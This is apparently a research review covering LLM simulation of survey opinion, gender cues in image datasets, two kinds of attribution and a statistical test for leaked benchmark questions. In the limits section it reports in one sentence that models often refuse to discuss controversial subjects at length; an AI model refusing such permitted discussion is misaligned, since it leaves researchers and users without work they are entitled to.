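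Based on the paper's scores, the error fell by 32% to 40% across the four models, although the abstract gives a maximum of 46%. The models also improved on the General Social Survey and on groups missing from the training data.

A model could achieve this by learning about Americans in general and ignoring the group's name. Suh and colleagues tested for this by comparing a model's prediction for one education level with the real answers of people at every other level. Real people's answers differ more as the gap in their education widens. The trained Llama 2 7B reproduced that pattern, including for levels it hadn't seen in training. Before training it did not, so the group's name had not been steering it usefully.

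More data should help further, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

Such training partly teaches a model to spread its answers more widely. Jo trained a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters on OpinionQA, which reduced its average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 before training to 0.13. Applying one temperature to all questions, with no training, reduced it to 0.17, so flattening the model's probabilities was enough to achieve more than half of the improvement.

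Kambhatla and colleagues correct the model's output without changing the model. They fit a regression from the share a model gives each answer to the share of real people who chose it, apply it to new questions from the same survey, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, if 25% of people typically choose an answer that the model puts at 60%, the regression lowers similar estimates.

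In tests by Kambhatla and colleagues across 15 models and three surveys, this correction raised alignment by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. One to ten real distributions were usually enough to fit it. Most of the gain came from methods that ask for single answers, which had much lower alignment before the correction. When the five main models stated percentages instead, the gain was about 5 points. A pollster with a handful of real results could use them either as examples in the prompt or to fit a correction, and Kambhatla and colleagues found the correction more consistent.

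Hu and colleagues ran the broadest test of prompting alone, with 45 models and 20 datasets that include surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 out of 100, and ten models did worse than an even split across the answer options. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made almost no difference.

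Scores fell by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model, when the prompt named a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and about 1 point for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

### Thin personas and life stories

Another response to weak steering is to question the persona, since "a Democrat" is a very short description of a person. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 124 Americans a two-hour, 141-item questionnaire and found that demographics explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people responded. Personas built from people's values and identity, without demographics, matched their behaviour well and with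 less bias.

This is a serious problem for anyone simulating individuals. It matters less for estimating a group's percentages, since a label can be a weak predictor of each member's views and still shift the group's average.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) drew richer personas from public records of people's behaviour in other domains. These rarely worked better than plain demographics, mostly because the people in the records differed from the target population. Matching the personas accurately to the target groups improved the results substantially.

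Thin personas also leave the model to fill in the rest, and it may do so differently each time. Lin and colleagues give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and a less active man if it talks to the other coach. An experiment comparing the coaches would then be testing them on two different people. Lin and colleagues detected this drift in several model families by asking the simulated users about traits that a conversation can't change, such as race. Adding relevant details to the persona reduced the drift.

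The Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* argues that much of the problem comes from using assistants, because post-training suppresses the variety of voices that a pretrained model has learned from millions of writers. It proposes having a pretrained model write life stories in reply to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself", and selecting stories so that their supposed authors match the target population. The model then continues each story by answering the survey. On Pew questions, the resulting distributions were closer to the real ones than those from existing persona methods.

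Some of the evidence supports this. Jang and colleagues showed that pretrained models are better at sampling. A bare group label failed to steer Llama 2 7B, which fits the idea that such models need more context. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pretrained models with their assistant versions and found that the assistants' advantage shrank steadily as human opinion became more divided, until the pretrained models were better on the most divided questions.

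Averaged over all questions, however, the larger assistants did better. They stated percentages, so they were never asked to play a person, while Hu and colleagues read the pretrained models' answers from token probabilities. It may well be better to use an assistant to estimate a population and a pretrained model with a life story to simulate its members.

Matching a group's answers to individual questions doesn't guarantee a realistic population. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used the World Values Survey to compare a model trained on demographic groups with one prompted to adopt personas. The trained model was better at matching the share of people who gave each answer to a question, but worse at matching how answers to different questions were related. Neither model reproduced those relationships faithfully.

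### Limits and warnings

Meister and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and other researchers have found that models express different opinions when they answer in free text. Meister's team considered longer answers, but models often refuse to discuss controversial subjects at length, and there is no agreed way to score the results. The team also covered only a small number of groups. Surveys are imperfect too, since opinions change and people sometimes give the answer that sounds respectable.

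They warn that a model good at imitating a group could produce misinformation aimed at that group, or persuade its members. They also worry that publishing a benchmark for simulating people will encourage the practice, and they ask others to use it only to find out what models can and can't do. They don't set a score at which a system becomes safe to deploy, because they think the right threshold depends too much on the setting for one number to be useful.

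They also caution against optimizing the metric without checking what happens to particular groups. For example, the correction that Kambhatla and colleagues tested on a global health survey raised the average alignment of five models from 82.3 to about 87.5. Western Africa went from 80.6 to 89.4, but Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

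## Earlier research on image datasets, attribution and leaked test questions

Meister had already recommended disaggregated evaluation in her work on images. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Dora Zhao and colleagues studied whether researchers can remove information about gender from photographs. Meister and Zhao were joint first authors and did the work as students at Princeton. The paper appeared in 2023 at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference.

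### Gender cues in images

Image models often treat men and women differently, for example when they tag or caption photographs. Some remedies, known as "fairness through blindness", try to hide gender from the model, usually by blurring or covering the person. This works only if the rest of the picture contains no trace of gender. To check for such traces, Meister and colleagues hid different parts of each picture and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender label from what was left. If the classifier did better than chance, the remaining part still contained a gender cue, or "gender artifact". The labels are binary and record how other people perceived the person's gender. The team opposes automated gender recognition and used the classifier only to study the datasets.

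They scored the classifier by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random image labeled female than to a random image labeled male. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Accuracy would be misleading because 69.2% of the labels in COCO, their main dataset, are male, so a classifier that always answered "male" would be 69.2% accurate but have an AUC of 50%.

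| What the classifier saw | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| Full image | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| List of the objects present | 75.4% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Size and position of the rectangle only | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

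Three colour values per image were enough to predict the labels "male" and "female" better than chance, probably because many of the men in COCO are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Objects also help predict the label, with skateboards and ties linked to "male" and handbags and hair driers to "female". Even ten object types picked at random from COCO's 80 gave an AUC of 58.0%, so deleting a few telltale objects wouldn't solve the problem.

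Some of these cues are weak. A score of 58% means the classifier ranks the two images in the wrong order 42% of the time. The scenery also doesn't account for all of the 70.8%, because the rectangle covering the person still shows their size and position.

Meister and colleagues then examined an adversarial method, in which one network deletes pixels to keep another from predicting gender from the rest. Of the deleted pixels, 76.8% came from the scene and 23.2% from the person. They correctly take this as evidence that such methods remove more from the scene than from the person, but the figure doesn't show that the method targets the background. A person takes up only 13% to 18% of a COCO image on average, so deleting pixels at random would also remove mostly scene. The method also deleted about a fifth of the background, and a model may need that part of the picture to recognize objects.

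They conclude that removing gender cues is largely infeasible, mainly because removing them all would mean changing colours, poses, objects and framing, which would destroy much of the dataset's usefulness. They advise researchers to use "fairness-aware" methods, which explicitly take group membership into account, for example by training a separate classifier for each group. They also recommend reporting results separately by group, and by type of scene where scenes differ between groups.

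They don't claim that the cues are necessarily harmful, or that a model trained for another task would use them. A classifier trained to predict gender will use any correlation it can, so its AUC shows what information is available but doesn't measure how much an ordinary captioning model relies on it.

### Two meanings of attribution

If a language model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, a user may want a source that supports the figure, while a developer may want to know which training documents led the model to produce it. Researchers call both of these "attribution" but had mostly studied them separately. In 2023 Theodora Worledge and Judy Hanwen Shen led an attempt to describe both in one framework. The team presented it at the NeurIPS workshop *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, whose programme lists Meister third of five authors.

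Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement. The same sources would support the statement whichever model wrote it, and they don't have to be in the training data. Contributive attribution identifies training sources that influenced the output, by comparing the model with one trained without a given source.

The framework represents both as an attribution set:

A = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

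Here Z contains the parts of the output that need a source, such as its sentences, and D contains the possible sources. The evaluator v scores each pair, and the set contains every pair that scores at least α. A corroborative evaluator gives 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 otherwise. "Support" can mean that the source matches the statement exactly, paraphrases it or logically entails it. A contributive evaluator scores how much the source affected the model's output.

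Most contributive methods measure a change in loss, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Worledge, Shen, Meister and their co-authors proposed measuring a change in meaning instead. In their example, a model answers "3,475 kilometers", and the researcher retrains it without source s and asks again:

- If the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", it no longer implies the original figure, so s contributed.
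- If the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is the same, so s did not contribute.

A loss-based method could still give s a high score in the metres case, because the retrained model might assign a low probability to the exact words "3,475 kilometers". The proposal better matches what a user would mean by asking whether a source mattered. But retraining a large model once for every document would take too much computation to be feasible, and the team knew of no method for language models that measured changes in meaning.

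Some uses need only one kind of attribution. Fact-checking needs corroboration, and paying authors for their influence on a model's output needs contribution. Debugging needs both, because an influential document may be unrelated to the subject of a wrong answer, and deleting it might not correct the answer. An audit for memorization also needs both, because it must show that the output matches a training document and that the document influenced the output. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract might want to check that the draft doesn't take terms from another state's contracts (contribution) and complies with current local law (corroboration).

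### Later work on attribution

*ContextCite* (2024) adopts the distinction and applies contributive attribution to documents in the prompt, which a researcher can remove without retraining the model. It illustrates the difference between the two kinds of attribution with a model that misreads a passage and makes a false statement. There may be no source that supports the statement, but a contributive method can still find the passage the model misread.

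Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much the passages that state a fact differ from those that influence a model's answer. They searched all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters for the sources of 5,415 facts. Keyword search put a passage that stated the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts. Their method, which estimates influence from the model's gradients (how its parameters would change in training), did so for only 51.5%. To test influence, they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. The passages from their method raised the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much as those from keyword search.

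Many influential passages merely made an answer more plausible. For a question about one man's native language, for instance, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. The gap between supporting and influential passages narrowed but didn't close as models grew.

When a model's training data is public, all of it can now be searched. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI that matches a model's answer word for word against 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about 4.5 seconds. When the model solved a competition problem, the system found one of the model's calculations verbatim in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither evidence that a document caused the output nor a citation in support of it. The system finds candidates for both kinds of attribution, which the user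 still has to check.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the system was ineffective on code snippets longer than 15 tokens after someone renamed the variables, because every new name breaks the match.

Newer influence methods still mostly measure loss. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards and away from its own output, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. The closest work to the moon proposal is *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which trains models to state which information they relied on, using labels based on whether that information influenced the answer. It covers material given to the model when it answers, such as search results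 and users' suggestions. There still seems to be no practical way to measure how one training document changes the meaning of an answer.

### A test for leaked questions

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) addressed the narrower question of whether a model's training data contained a particular benchmark. Benchmark questions are often public, so they can end up in the web text that developers use for training. A high score may then partly reflect memory, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check. Yonatan Oren led the project, and the paper lists Oren, Meister and Niladri Chatterji as equal technical contributors. Oren and colleagues presented it as a talk at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, where it received an honorable mention.

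The test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to other orders. If the published order is random, a model that has memorized the file should do this, but a model that has never seen the benchmark should show no such systematic tendency.

The simplest version computes the log-probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in many shuffled orders. The p-value is the share of orders, counting the published one, that are at least as probable as the published order. With 100 shuffles it can't fall below 1/101, and a p-value near 10⁻¹¹ would take about 100 billion shuffles. The sharded test avoids this limit:

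1. Divide the benchmark into shards of consecutive questions. With 1,000 questions and 50 shards, each has 20.
2. Compute the log-probability of each shard in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each shard several times and average the log-probabilities.
4. Subtract this average from the published order's log-probability.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average difference across shards is above zero.

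The published order now only has to score higher than the average shuffle fairly consistently across shards. Suppose the average difference is half the standard deviation between shards. With 50 shards, the t-statistic is 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, which gives a p-value below 0.001 even though the average shuffle would score higher in roughly three shards out of ten. The sharded test's guarantee against false positives is approximate and improves with more shards.

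To see whether the test worked, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text containing ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48) and detected all seven that appeared ten times or more (p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower). In a second trial with fewer copies, it began to detect some sets at two copies, and the detection threshold was around four.

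They then audited four public models (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL) on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread leaks. The clearest exception was Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. Across about 30 tests, the chance of at least one result that low is about 3% even if nothing has leaked, so they were right to treat it cautiously. The results for MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, hinted at a mild leak into LLaMA2 and Mistral. But the team had first excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test had flagged them as leaked into models that couldn't have seen them, so the test's guarantee no longer applied.

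### False alarms and missed leaks

The test requires the model's log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, so it cannot be used on models whose providers withhold them. Log-probabilities suit this test because it depends on the probability the model assigns to a particular text, though they were a poor guide to group opinion in Meister's later benchmark.

The test also works only if the model memorized the questions in their published order. It can't detect a leak if a developer shuffled the questions before training or the model saw only paraphrases. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) objects that this assumption often fails. The objection limits what can be concluded from a negative result but doesn't undermine a positive one.

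Positive results depend on a different assumption, that the published order is random. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models with 7 billion parameters and reported that multilingual benchmarks had leaked into all of them except the base version of Gemma. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model could assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen it.

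Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) found a probable false alarm of this kind in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*. The simpler version of the test flagged one model on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images (p = 0.002), but it also flagged BLIP-2, a general model with no known training on medical questions (p = 0.0016). Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the benchmark's order, which groups questions by source slide. On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, the test flagged all five audited models but not BLIP-2, which is much better evidence of a leak.

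A comparison model is therefore essential, and one may not be enough. A second general model, InstructBLIP, showed no effect on PathVQA, so an audit that used it as the only comparison would have reported a leak. Oren and colleagues relied mainly on a single comparison model, trained only on biomedical text, and on inspecting the files by hand. They asked benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before release and to state that they had done so, which would remove the problem.

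Researchers still use the test, often alongside others. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) combined it with two other detectors to screen 14 models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applied it to eight small models and AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and found no significant sign of a leak. That is weak evidence that the list hadn't leaked, because smaller models generally memorize less, and the smallest of the eight has 135 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the model in the original trial.

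Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, analyse this problem for detectors that score questions individually. Such a detector's ability to find a leak depends on α × e × √m, where α is the leaked share of the benchmark, e is the gap between the detector's scores for leaked and clean questions (in standard deviations), and m is the number of questions. By their approximate formula, a detector with e = 0.5 and 1,000 questions would have an 80% chance of finding a leak of about 16% of the benchmark. Finding a leak half that size with the same probability would take four times as many questions. They also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

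*DyePack* proposes that benchmark creators make detection easier by planting extra samples with randomly chosen target answers in the test set before release. A model that reproduces those answers has almost certainly trained on the file, and the check doesn't need log-probabilities. The method can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) present a related test for a developer who suspects that someone else's model is a copy of theirs. Models memorize later training examples better than earlier ones, so a copy should give higher probabilities to text that came late in the original training run. The developer shuffled that data and knows the order, so the test doesn't have to assume that a file from another source is in random order. Across more than 40 models derived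 from known originals, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaked test questions mostly raised their scores by similar amounts. Leaks may therefore matter little to someone choosing between two models, but they should matter more to someone who wants to know how well either model can do the task.
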